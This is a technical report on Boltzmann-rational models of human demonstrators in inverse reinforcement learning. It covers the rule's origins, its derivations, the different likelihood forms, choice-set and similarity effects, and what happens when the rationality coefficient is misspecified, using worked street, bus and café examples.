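# Boltzmann-rational models of human demonstrators and the choice of a rationality coefficient

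## Inferring a reward from an imperfect demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what a person, called the demonstrator, wants from what they do. The demonstrator's wants are represented by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Researchers use IRL to model human and animal behaviour, and to teach machines tasks whose aims are hard to write down. For teaching, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer recovering the reward to having the machine copy the demonstrator, because the machine can compute a new course of action from the same reward function when the environment changes.

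Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not determine the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an IRL method also needs a model of how reward leads to behaviour. This demonstrator model usually describes a person who mostly picks good actions but sometimes slips, with a single number for how reliable the person is.

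### A walker with two possible goals

A woman stands on a straight street, with a bakery three blocks to the west and a library three blocks to the east. She walks one block west, turns round, and walks four blocks east to the library. Most onlookers would suppose that she wanted to go to the library all along and set off the wrong way.

To turn that judgement into a calculation, IRL borrows the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a choice made in steps. An MDP has a set of states (here, positions on the street), a set of actions (one block west or one block east) and a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. The reward function R(s, a) completes it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either outright or with certain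 probabilities. The Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

Suppose the walker receives a reward of −1 for each block until she reaches her goal, and no reward after that. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses a similar scheme in its mazes. We can leave out discounting because the walk ends. If she wants the library, going east from the starting point has a Q-value of −3. Going west has a Q-value of −5, because she walks one block and is then four blocks from the library. The gap is 2 at every point between the two buildings. If she wants the bakery, the same numbers hold with east and west swapped.

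The learner, meaning the person or program that does the inferring, begins with a prior: a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour, say one half each. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward function were the true one, and it comes from the demonstrator model. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, yields the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the behaviour:

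P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / P(behaviour)

If the learner instead assumes that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, the woman's first block west has zero likelihood under the library reward, because an optimal walker heading for the library never steps west. The posterior for the library drops to zero and stays there, since multiplying zero by any later likelihood still gives zero. The learner is now certain that she wants the bakery. Then she steps east, which an optimal walker heading for the bakery never does, so the bakery is ruled out too. By the time she enters the library, the learner has no hypothesis left, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

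Adding more candidate rewards does not solve this problem. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) express perfect rationality as a set of hard constraints that require the chosen option to earn at least as much reward as every alternative. After a mistake, these constraints rule out the true reward and leave only rewards under which the mistaken choice was optimal. One such reward could include a special reward for touching the corner one block west. Another is a reward of zero everywhere, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes any demonstrated behaviour optimal.

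### The Boltzmann rule

The remedy is to make better actions more likely without making worse ones impossible. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

The sum runs over the choice set, the options from which the learner supposes the demonstrator chose. The rationality coefficient β measures the demonstrator's reliability: 0 is random choice and infinity is perfect choice. Its inverse, 1/β, often goes by the name of temperature, after the distribution in physics that has the same form. Only differences in value count, since a constant added to every Q-value cancels. With two options, the chance of picking the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), which for a gap of one unit comes to:

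| β | Chance of picking the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

On the street the gap is 2, so a walker with β = 1 turns the right way 88.1% of the time. If she wants the library, she made one wrong choice and four right ones, which has a likelihood of 0.119 × 0.881⁴, or about 0.072. If she wants the bakery, she made one right choice and four wrong ones, which has a likelihood of about 0.00018. From an even prior, the posterior for the library falls to 11.9% after the wrong turn on the first block, returns to 50% after the second block and ends at 99.8% as later evidence outweighs the mistake. With β = 0.5, the posterior ends at 95.3% because each choice is weaker evidence.

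Under the Boltzmann rule, the frequency of a demonstrator's mistakes also reveals how strong their preferences are. Perfect choices would not reveal this. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that maximising behaviour depends only on the order of the options, so any increasing transformation of a utility function fits the same choices. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone who takes tea over coffee 73% of the time has a value gap of 1/β, and someone with the same β who does so 88% of the time has a gap twice as large. Because the learner infers preferences partly from errors, a wrong model of the errors can distort the preferences it infers.

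### Where the rule came from

The formula is older than IRL. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave each option a positive weight and made its chance of being chosen proportional to that weight. He derived this rule from an axiom whose main consequence is that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If the weight is exp(β × value), Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann rule. Economists derived the same formula from random-utility models, in which people choose what is best for them at that moment, but the analyst cannot observe everything that affects their choice. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden made such models a standard tool for studying choices such as how commuters travel.

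IRL began without a model of noise in the demonstrator's behavior. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for "observed, optimal behavior". Their main concern was that many reward functions fit the same behavior, and they proposed choosing one that maximally distinguishes the observed policy from other policies. They did not discuss how the human produced the policy. Cundy and Filan (2018) note in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell therefore implicitly assumed optimality.

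Meanwhile, cognitive scientists were studying how people infer one another's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treated an observer as inverting a model of another person's planning. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, open with a woman who walks down a street, pauses and runs back the other way. She may be behaving erratically, have finished an errand or have changed her mind. They built a model for each explanation, each using a Boltzmann policy, and asked 16 people to judge which of three marked goals a figure in a maze was heading for. The model with one fixed goal, which must treat every detour as noise, reached a correlation of at most 0.83 with people's ratings. The model with a possible stop on the way reached 0.94, and the model in which the goal can change reached 0.98.

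The experiment tested onlookers, not walkers, so it is not evidence that people act in a Boltzmann-rational way. But it does show that the street example assumed the woman's goal was among the candidate rewards. A learner who considers only "bakery" and "library" has to treat the first block as a mistake, even if she went west to post a letter. β then has to account for any behavior driven by a reward missing from the list.

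Ramachandran and Amir introduced the exponential likelihood to IRL. They assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time, which lets the learner multiply the probabilities of separate actions. Their coefficient, α, represents the learner's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They justify the exponential form by saying that it satisfies their assumptions and is "easy to reason with".

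Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of flawed simulated demonstrator. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases the method recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Neither demonstrator was built to follow the Boltzmann rule, so the results are mildly reassuring about applying the method to demonstrators that don't fit its model, though both were near-optimal programs and not people. The paper's formula for the posterior folds the denominator of the Boltzmann rule into a constant, but that denominator changes with the reward function, so an implementation has to keep it when comparing rewards.

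A year later Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole routes instead of single actions, so a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. They fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their formula has no separate β because scaling up all the reward weights has the same effect as raising β.

### Why an exponential

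Plenty of rules make better actions likelier. Three arguments single out the exponential one, and they rest on quite different pictures of the person.

In the random-utility argument, the demonstrator does maximise, but maximises a disturbed version of the value. Option i looks to be worth u_i = r_i + e_i, where r_i is its true value and e_i is a random error, and the demonstrator takes whichever option looks best. Let the errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). To find the chance that option i wins, take the probability density that it looks to be worth u, multiply by the chance that every other option looks to be worth less, and add up over all u:

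P(i) = ∫ β exp(−β(u − r_i)) × exp(−exp(−βu) × Σ_j exp(βr_j)) du = exp(βr_i) / Σ_j exp(βr_j)

The result is exactly the Boltzmann rule. Here β measures how precisely the person perceives value, since the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, in units of reward.

The argument requires errors that have this shape, have the same spread for every option, and are independent across options. Independence is the most doubtful of these conditions. Suppose a walker takes the street and the park path equally often. If the learner lists the street's two pavements as separate options of equal value, the rule lowers the park's predicted share from a half to a third. But whatever makes one pavement look attractive to a real walker probably makes the other look attractive too, so the park's share should hardly change.

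The example depends on Luce's starting axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Boltzmann choice probabilities satisfy this axiom, although Cundy and Filan list it among the principles that Boltzmann-rationality violates. Dividing one Boltzmann probability by another cancels their shared denominator, so the odds between two options are the same whatever else is available. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in a 1960 review of Luce's book that people's choices need not satisfy the axiom.

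Jeon and colleagues offer a second argument, which concerns the learner's knowledge more than the demonstrator's psychology. Suppose the learner knows only that the demonstrator's reward falls short of the best available by ε on average. Many probability distributions over the options have that average. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the learner chooses the most spread-out of them, which assumes the least beyond what the learner knows. Maximising −Σ p log p while holding the average reward fixed gives log p(c) = β r(c) + constant, which is the Boltzmann rule, with β as the Lagrange multiplier on the reward constraint.

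Average reward increases with β, so each permitted error corresponds to exactly one coefficient. β approaches infinity as the error approaches zero, and it equals 0 when the error matches that of random choice. Larger errors give a negative β, which describes a person who tends to choose worse options. The upper limit on the error is the gap in reward between the best and worst options (the appendix prints this limit with its sign reversed).

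The one-to-one link between average error and β holds only for a given reward function and choice set. With two options one unit apart, an average error of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1. With ten options, nine of them one unit worse than the best, the same average error requires a β of about 3.2. A person who is equally careful in both settings, as measured by average error, therefore has two different coefficients.

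The derivation covers a person about whom the learner knows only an average shortfall. Jeon and colleagues overstate this result when they call Boltzmann-rationality equivalent to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Someone who accepts anything above a threshold has no reason to favour the best acceptable option over the second best, and never takes an option below the threshold. A Boltzmann-rational person favours the better option and sometimes takes one below the threshold.

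The remaining argument treats deliberation as costly. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) describe a decision-maker who starts with default probabilities p₀ over the actions and pays to move away from them. The payment is proportional to the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old, a measure of how far apart the two are. The decision-maker maximises expected reward minus 1/β times that relative entropy, and the best policy is

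p(a) ∝ p₀(a) × exp(β r(a))

On this reading, a high β means that thinking takes little effort, and the mistakes result from a sensible way to save effort. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) derive a formula of the same form for people who don't know what their options are worth and must expend effort to get information before choosing. In their version, the starting weights are the person's overall probabilities of choosing each option, which the optimisation also determines.

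Both accounts reduce to the plain Boltzmann rule only if the person starts out indifferent between the options, and habits violate that condition. For example, suppose two actions differ by one unit of reward, β = 1, and a woman's default is to take the worse action 90% of the time. If she deliberates as well as her limits allow, she still picks the better action only 23% of the time. A learner that applies the plain rule to enough of her choices will infer that she prefers the worse action, and no positive value of β will correct this error.

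## Writing the likelihood: what the noise applies to

Applying the Boltzmann rule to behaviour over many steps requires deciding whether an option is a single action or a whole route, and whether an action's value should assume perfect choices afterwards. Researchers commonly use three likelihoods, which differ on these points and can lead to very different interpretations of the same behaviour.

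### Noise on each action

The street example applied the rule to each action separately, using optimal Q-values. For a list D of observed states and actions, the likelihood is

P(D | R) = Π_t exp(β Q*(s_t, a_t)) / Σ_a exp(β Q*(s_t, a))

This is Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, and it is still in use. For instance, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to infer rewards from the raw screen images of Atari games. The formula leaves out the transition probabilities T because they don't depend on the reward and so cancel from the posterior. The learner therefore evaluates each choice by its expected return when the person made it, regardless of the outcome.

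Q* is the value of an action if the person acts optimally from the next step on, even though the same formula gives her a chance of making a mistake at every step. A clumsy walker has good reason to avoid a cliff path that a sure-footed one would take. Under this likelihood, her clumsiness doesn't lower the path's value, so a learner who sees her take the road instead will infer that she made a mistake or dislikes the path itself.

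### Values that include later noise

The maximum causal entropy model replaces Q* with "soft" values, which allow for noise in later choices:

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

The person then picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β Q_soft(s, a)). Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive the model in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by looking for a policy that matches the demonstrator's average features (measurable properties of the behaviour, such as distance walked) and is otherwise as random as possible. The weights that enforce the match become the weights of the reward function. "Causal" means that each action may depend on past states but not on future ones (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, 2026).

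The soft value of a state is never lower than the value of its best action, and it grows with the number of actions. Suppose a walker chooses between a street that leads to one café, worth 1 to her, and a street that leads to a square with ten cafés, each worth 0. With β = 1, the square has a soft value of log 10, or about 2.3, so the model gives her a 79% probability of heading there. With optimal Q-values, the probability is 27%.

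The more sensible prediction depends on what the noise represents. If it represents tastes the learner can't see, ten cafés are worth more than one because the walker can pick whichever suits her that day. If it represents slips, the extra cafés only give her more ways to slip. Soft values don't account for the risk of slipping on the cliff path either, since the chance of falling never lowers V_soft below the value of walking safely. A learner who thinks the walker allows for her own slips should instead value each state at the average of its Q-values, weighted by the walker's probability of taking each action.

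Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) use soft values for demonstrations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their printed formula for V_soft adds the policy's entropy without dividing it by β, so it agrees with the formula above only when β = 1.

### Noise over whole routes

Maximum entropy IRL, the whole-route model of Ziebart and colleagues, gives each trajectory τ, or complete sequence of states and actions, a probability that depends on its total reward R(τ):

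P(τ | R) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(β R(τ′))

If every action has a deterministic result and there is no discounting, this likelihood is the same as the one with soft values. The log-probability of each action is β(Q_soft − V_soft), and Q_soft is the immediate reward plus the V_soft of the next state. Adding the log-probabilities along the route cancels every V_soft except the one at the start, which leaves β times the total reward, minus a constant.

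The two likelihoods come apart when outcomes are partly luck. Suppose a woman can walk to the library, a trip worth 5 to her, or wait for a bus. Half the time the bus comes promptly and the trip is worth 8. Half the time it comes very late and the trip is worth 0. Waiting is worth 4 on average, one unit less than walking. For β = 1, the likelihoods predict:

| What the noise applies to | Chance that she waits for the bus |
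|---|---|
| Each action, optimal Q-values | 26.9% |
| Each action, soft values | 26.9% |
| Whole trajectories, weighted by the probability of their chance events | 90.9% |
| Whole trajectories, each outcome treated as an option | 95.3% |

The last row uses the trajectory formula unchanged, with "walk", "prompt bus" and "late bus" as three options. It gives the late bus a probability of 0.03%, although anyone who waits has a 50% chance of getting it. When the bus comes late, the learner treats the delay as the woman's choice and shifts towards rewards under which she likes waiting at bus stops. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this formula for demonstrations because people cannot choose a trajectory in advance when the outcomes of their actions are random.

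For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply exp(β R(τ)) by the transition probabilities along the route. The woman's options then have weights of exp(5), about 148, for walking and ½exp(0) + ½exp(8), about 1,491, for waiting. The exponential makes the prompt bus count for far more than the late one, so waiting is treated as if it were worth 7.3 instead of its average of 4. Suppose she walks 73% of the time because walking has the higher average. A learner who sees this and knows the other two values would conclude that a prompt bus is worth only 4.7 to her, when it is worth 8.

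Gleave and Toyer explain a related bias in terms of entropy. The entropy of whole trajectories is the entropy of the person's choices plus the entropy of the world's responses, so maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second part "bonus entropy". In the bus example, this bonus adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the value of waiting. Causal entropy includes only the entropy of the person's choices. A learner should therefore use the trajectory likelihood only where actions have nearly certain results, as with routes on a map, and use one of the action-based forms where chance affects the results.

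### Comparisons and stop buttons

The same rule covers behaviour that is not a demonstration at all. Jeon and colleagues describe each kind of feedback by a choice set and a grounding function, which assigns a robot trajectory, or a probability distribution over trajectories, to each option. When a person compares two trajectories A and B, the choice set is just those two:

P(A | R) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

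Jeon and colleagues model a person switching a robot off as a choice from the set "off" and "do nothing". Under "off", the robot follows its path up to that moment and then stands still, while under "do nothing" it finishes the path. In Ghosal and colleagues' model of a stop button, the person sees the planned path and chooses from all the available stopping times.

This difference changes the likelihood even when the rewards and β stay the same. Imagine a robot whose ten-step path gains 1 in each of the first five steps and loses 1 in each of the last five, and which earns nothing while standing still. A person with β = 1 wants to press the stop button after step five. If the only options are stopping then, worth 5, and letting the robot finish, worth 0, the person stops it 99.3% of the time. If all eleven stopping times are options, the person stops it after step five 46% of the time, because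 stopping a step early or late is nearly as good. Under both models, the button press is evidence to the learner that the rest of the path was bad. Under the eleven-option model, it is also evidence that the first five steps were worth having.

Options that nobody mentioned can also change the meaning of a sentence. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot that never moves, but Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so. Including "stay still" in the choice set therefore gives the learner evidence against that reading. An implicit choice set is useful because nobody has to list its members, but Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get the set wrong.

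To combine several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind. This assumes the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known. If a person makes the same mistake in a demonstration and in a later correction, that assumption fails, and the learner counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

### Units and the number of options

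β always multiplies the reward, so it has no meaning apart from the units of the reward. If the learner charges the walker 2 for each block instead of 1, every gap in value doubles, and β has to halve to predict the same behaviour. Counting a cost in pence instead of pounds divides β by 100.

The size of the choice set matters too. Suppose β = 2 and every option except the best is worth one unit less. With n options, the chance of picking the best is 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−2)):

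| Number of options | Chance of picking the best one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

For someone to pick the best of 100 options as reliably as the better of two, β would have to be 6.6. We therefore cannot simply reuse a β from pairwise comparisons in a model of demonstrations, where the person may have thousands of possible trajectories. A low β for demonstrations also does not by itself mean that someone is careless.

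The length of a step has a similar effect. In the street example, a wrong turn reduced the walker's total reward by 2, because she had to retrace a whole block. If the learner records her position every half block, a wrong step reduces it by only 1. With β still at 1, the chance of a wrong step rises from 12% to 27%, although the walker has not changed.

### Counting the same route ten times

Some options in a large choice set are practically the same. If one route passes an obstacle on the left and ten nearly identical routes of equal reward pass it on the right, the Boltzmann rule gives the left route a probability of only 1/11. Changing β doesn't help, because the rule gives routes with equal rewards the same probability at every β.

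Continuous movement makes the problem hard to avoid. A robot arm can follow any number of slightly different paths, and some regions contain many more of them than others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) propose a correction in *LESS is More*. Their starting point is an economic model in which a person picks an attribute and then picks an option that has it. LESS divides the weight of each trajectory by its total similarity to all the trajectories available, including itself. With β written in, the rule is

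P(τ | R) ∝ exp(β R(τ)) / Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′)

Here s measures how similar the features of two trajectories are. We can set it to 1 for identical trajectories and close to 0 for very different ones. If the ten right-hand routes have identical features, each has a total similarity of 10 and the left route has a total of 1. Together the ten then weigh as much as the left route, so the left route's probability returns to 1/2. If the similarity between any two right-hand routes is only 0.5, each has a total of 5.5 and the left route's probability is 35%.

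The result therefore depends on the bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls as features differ. Bobu and colleagues choose it by fitting a density estimate to a sample of trajectories. Their printed criterion counts each trajectory's similarity to itself, so the fit improves without limit as the bandwidth shrinks to zero. In that limit, the correction disappears for any trajectories that differ at all. To avoid this, an implementation has to leave each trajectory out of its own sum when choosing the bandwidth.

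To test the model on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The control group had one good path on the left and its mirror image on the right, and 47.5% went left. The second group had two more right-hand paths with the same length and number of turns. Given the control result, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%.

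Of the 37 people in the second group, 41% went left, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The sample is small, however, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 57%, so extra options may still draw some people to the right. The participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found that inference was more accurate when the learner used the model that had produced the data. This was also true of Boltzmann demonstrations, so LESS helps only to the extent that people group similar options.

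Bobu and colleagues' robot-arm test used demonstrations from 12 people, who physically guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a coffee mug. Depending on the task, they had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. It is impossible to sum over every path the arm could take, so the learner has to use a sample of paths in place of the full choice set. The researchers drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 paths, and measured how much the posterior varied between samples.

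For single demonstrations of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than the Boltzmann rule with samples of 10, 30 and 100 paths, but the two did not differ significantly with 300 or 1,000. The trend was similar in the table task. In the task about the person's own body, the models differed significantly only with 1,000 paths. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent than LESS.

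Bobu and colleagues suggest that the crowding of the paths explains the reversal. Under the Boltzmann rule, a demonstration is stronger evidence when it has fewer similar alternatives. With 12 demonstrations, at least one is likely to lie in a sparse region and dominate the posterior whichever paths the learner samples. The posterior is then stable, but may be centered on the wrong reward. The people's true rewards were unknown, so the test measured consistency, not accuracy. The result still gives a practical reason to repeat an inference with several samples of paths before trusting it.

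### When the person had different options

LESS changes how the learner counts options, but it still assumes that the person considered them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when this assumption is false in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because he notices only its flashy wrapping. A learner that assumes he also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

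Freedman and colleagues simulated the problem in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, each with a goal in one corner and lava of varying intensity. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set, while the learner assumed the person was choosing from another. The researchers ran 24 random cases for each type of mismatch and compared the true reward this learner earned with the reward earned by a learner that knew the right set. A negative loss in the table means that the learner happened to earn more by assuming the wrong set.

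| Assumed set, compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best path? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, so the averages reflect a minority of cases. The large figure in the last row has a standard deviation of 6.4 and a worst case of 24.7. Losses this large arise when the person picks the best of several poor paths and that path is the worst in the set the learner assumed. In one example, the demonstrated path was the longest in the learner's set and crossed the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted long paths and lava when the person wanted the opposite.

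Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is zero when the person would choose the same path from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Each harmful mismatch is then offset by an equally likely helpful one. There is little reason to expect this symmetry in practice, since a designer who assumes that people consider every possible path will always err in the same direction.

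Their simulations lead them to suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes the worst type of mismatch less likely. Their realistic cases show the limits of this advice. In the peanut example, the assumed set was too large. They also simulated a person who considers only paths that end at the goal, although a path that never reaches it would avoid the lava. The learner assumed the person could choose that path too, and lost 0.666 as a result. This is almost three times the average loss when the assumed set is too large and includes a best path the person could not choose.

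*I Know What You Meant* recommends the opposite, arguing that underestimating the choice set is risk-averse and has a better worst case. An extreme case supports this argument. If the assumed set contains only the path the person took, that path has probability 1 under every reward, and the posterior stays equal to the prior. But in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, sets that were too small tended to make the learner overconfident, so shrinking the set part of the way is not reliably cautious. Neither rule can replace finding out what the person could do and what they noticed. If that is impossible, the learner can run the inference with several plausible sets and see whether the preferred reward changes. If the person makes a choice outside the assumed set, the set is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe default policy.

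### What to record with a coefficient

Anyone who reports a β should say which likelihood it belongs to, what one unit of reward means, how long a step lasts and which discount factor the values use. They should also say how many options the choice set has, how the learner sampled them and whether the likelihood corrects for similar options. If the learner infers the reward, they should state the prior too, because it sets the typical size of a reward. Bajgar and colleagues, for example, state that their simulated demonstrators have β = 2 in 8 by 8 grids with normally distributed rewards.

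Giving the error rate that β predicts in a typical choice also helps, because readers can compare error rates across studies with different units. For the woman on the street, a usable entry would be "β = 1 per block walked, single actions with optimal Q-values, two directions, one block per step, no discounting, 12% wrong turns".

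## When a wrong coefficient only rescales the reward, and when it misleads

A learner rarely knows the demonstrator's β, so it uses an assumed coefficient, β̂, which may be wrong. Sometimes the error only scales the inferred reward up or down, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In other cases it reverses the learner's conclusion. Which happens depends on whether the inferred reward can take any scale, whether one β describes the person in every situation, what the learner will use the reward for, and how much data there is.

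### The same behaviour at another scale

If we multiply every reward by a positive number c, every Q-value changes by the same factor. The definition of Q* adds rewards, weights them by probabilities and takes maxima, and a positive factor passes through all three operations. Writing Q*_R for the Q-values under reward R, this gives

β̂ × Q*_(β/β̂)R(s, a) = β̂ × (β/β̂) × Q*_R(s, a) = β × Q*_R(s, a)

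The Boltzmann rule depends only on the product of the coefficient and the Q-values. A person with coefficient β and reward R therefore behaves exactly like a person with coefficient β̂ and reward (β/β̂)R. The same holds for soft values, because multiplying both of their equations by β leaves β and R only as the product βR. The whole-trajectory likelihood also depends on β and R only through the product βR(τ).

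Consider again the walker who loses 1 for each block and has β = 1. She turns the right way 88.1% of the time, and each row of this table fits her perfectly:

| β̂ | Inferred cost per block | Inferred gap between the two turns | Predicted share of right turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 88.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 88.1% |

The learner cannot tell the rows apart, however many walks it observes. Even with unlimited data, it learns only the exact probability p of a right turn, from which it infers a gap of log(p / (1 − p)) / β̂. A β̂ that is five times too high therefore makes every inferred gap five times too small.

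Scale is not the only thing that behaviour leaves open. In the causal entropy model, the soft-value formulas rearrange to

R(s, a) = (1/β̂) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and V can be any function of the state. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe all the rewards that fit a given policy by varying V. They assume the entropy weight, 1/β in this report's notation, is known. If the learner guesses the weight instead, the guess sets the size of the first term and therefore the scale of the reward.

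The terms in V are an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step for some function Φ. On the street, this could mean a bonus of 5 for arriving at a corner and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. Anyone who passes through gains nothing overall, so the bonus doesn't change any decision. A second kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action without altering their average. If a prompt bus and a late one are equally likely, waiting has the same value whether they are worth 8 and 0 or 6 and 2.

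Potential shaping and this redistribution are the only changes to a reward that do not affect Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and the same is true of the causal entropy model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also take any value in events that never happen under the person's policy. So with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward, a learner that assumes the wrong β̂ recovers the true reward multiplied by β/β̂, apart from changes that affect no decision.

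### What survives a wrong model

The walker's table shows that an error in β can be harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which other errors are harmless. In their set-up, the person's policy follows from the true reward under one demonstrator model, but the learner assumes another. The learner is given the whole policy, as if from unlimited data, and infers a reward that would produce this policy under its own model. They then compare the learnt reward with the true one.

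A learnt reward can be compared with the true reward by two standards. Under the weaker one, the two rewards must have the same optimal policies. Under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that the weaker standard is enough for someone who can compute an optimal policy. In most complex environments nobody can, so the learnt reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

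Theorem 3.2 applies the stricter standard to a learner that models the person with the Boltzmann rule and optimal Q-values. The learner ranks policies correctly if the person does follow this rule, whatever the two coefficients are. If the person follows any other rule that leaves every action possible, the learner gets the ranking wrong for at least one true reward, though it may still get the ranking right for a particular person.

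The proof builds on a result about rewards alone. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when we can turn one into the other by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The first two don't affect Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Multiplication is therefore the only change that alters the person's behaviour and preserves the ranking, and multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying β by c. Errors in β are the only errors that fit this description. (Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, although in their formula, as here, a higher β means more reliable choices.)

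Both β and β̂ must be positive and finite. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and the learner can't infer anything about the reward from those choices. If β is negative, a learner with a positive β̂ would mistake the person's dislikes for likes.

In their longer 2024 treatment, Skalse and Abate infer that many noisy models without the exponential form should also tolerate an error that amounts to a change of scale. They consider any demonstrator model whose predictions change continuously with the reward. If multiplying the reward by a positive number never changed the predicted behaviour, we could shrink any reward almost to zero without changing the prediction. By continuity, the model would then predict the same behaviour for every reward as for a reward of zero. A useful model therefore has to respond to the size of the reward somewhere.

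The Boltzmann rule does much better under the weaker standard used in Theorem 3.1. A learner that uses this rule recovers the right optimal policies from any person who gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most likely. This works because any policy with no zero probabilities is Boltzmann-rational for some reward, with the logarithms of the probabilities serving as Q-values. The learner infers these Q-values, which are highest for the same actions as the true Q-values. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would also cope with a person who never takes some actions, by treating those actions as very unlikely.

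Suppose three cafés are worth 10, 9 and 0 to a woman, and she goes to the best one 60% of the time and to each of the others 20% of the time. Her choices are not Boltzmann-rational, because she picks the café worth 9 no more often than the one worth 0. A learner with β̂ = 1 infers that the best café is worth log 3, or about 1.1, more than either of the others. It correctly sends her to the best café, but it also infers that the other two are equally good. If the best one closes, it has no basis for ranking the café worth 9 above the one worth 0.

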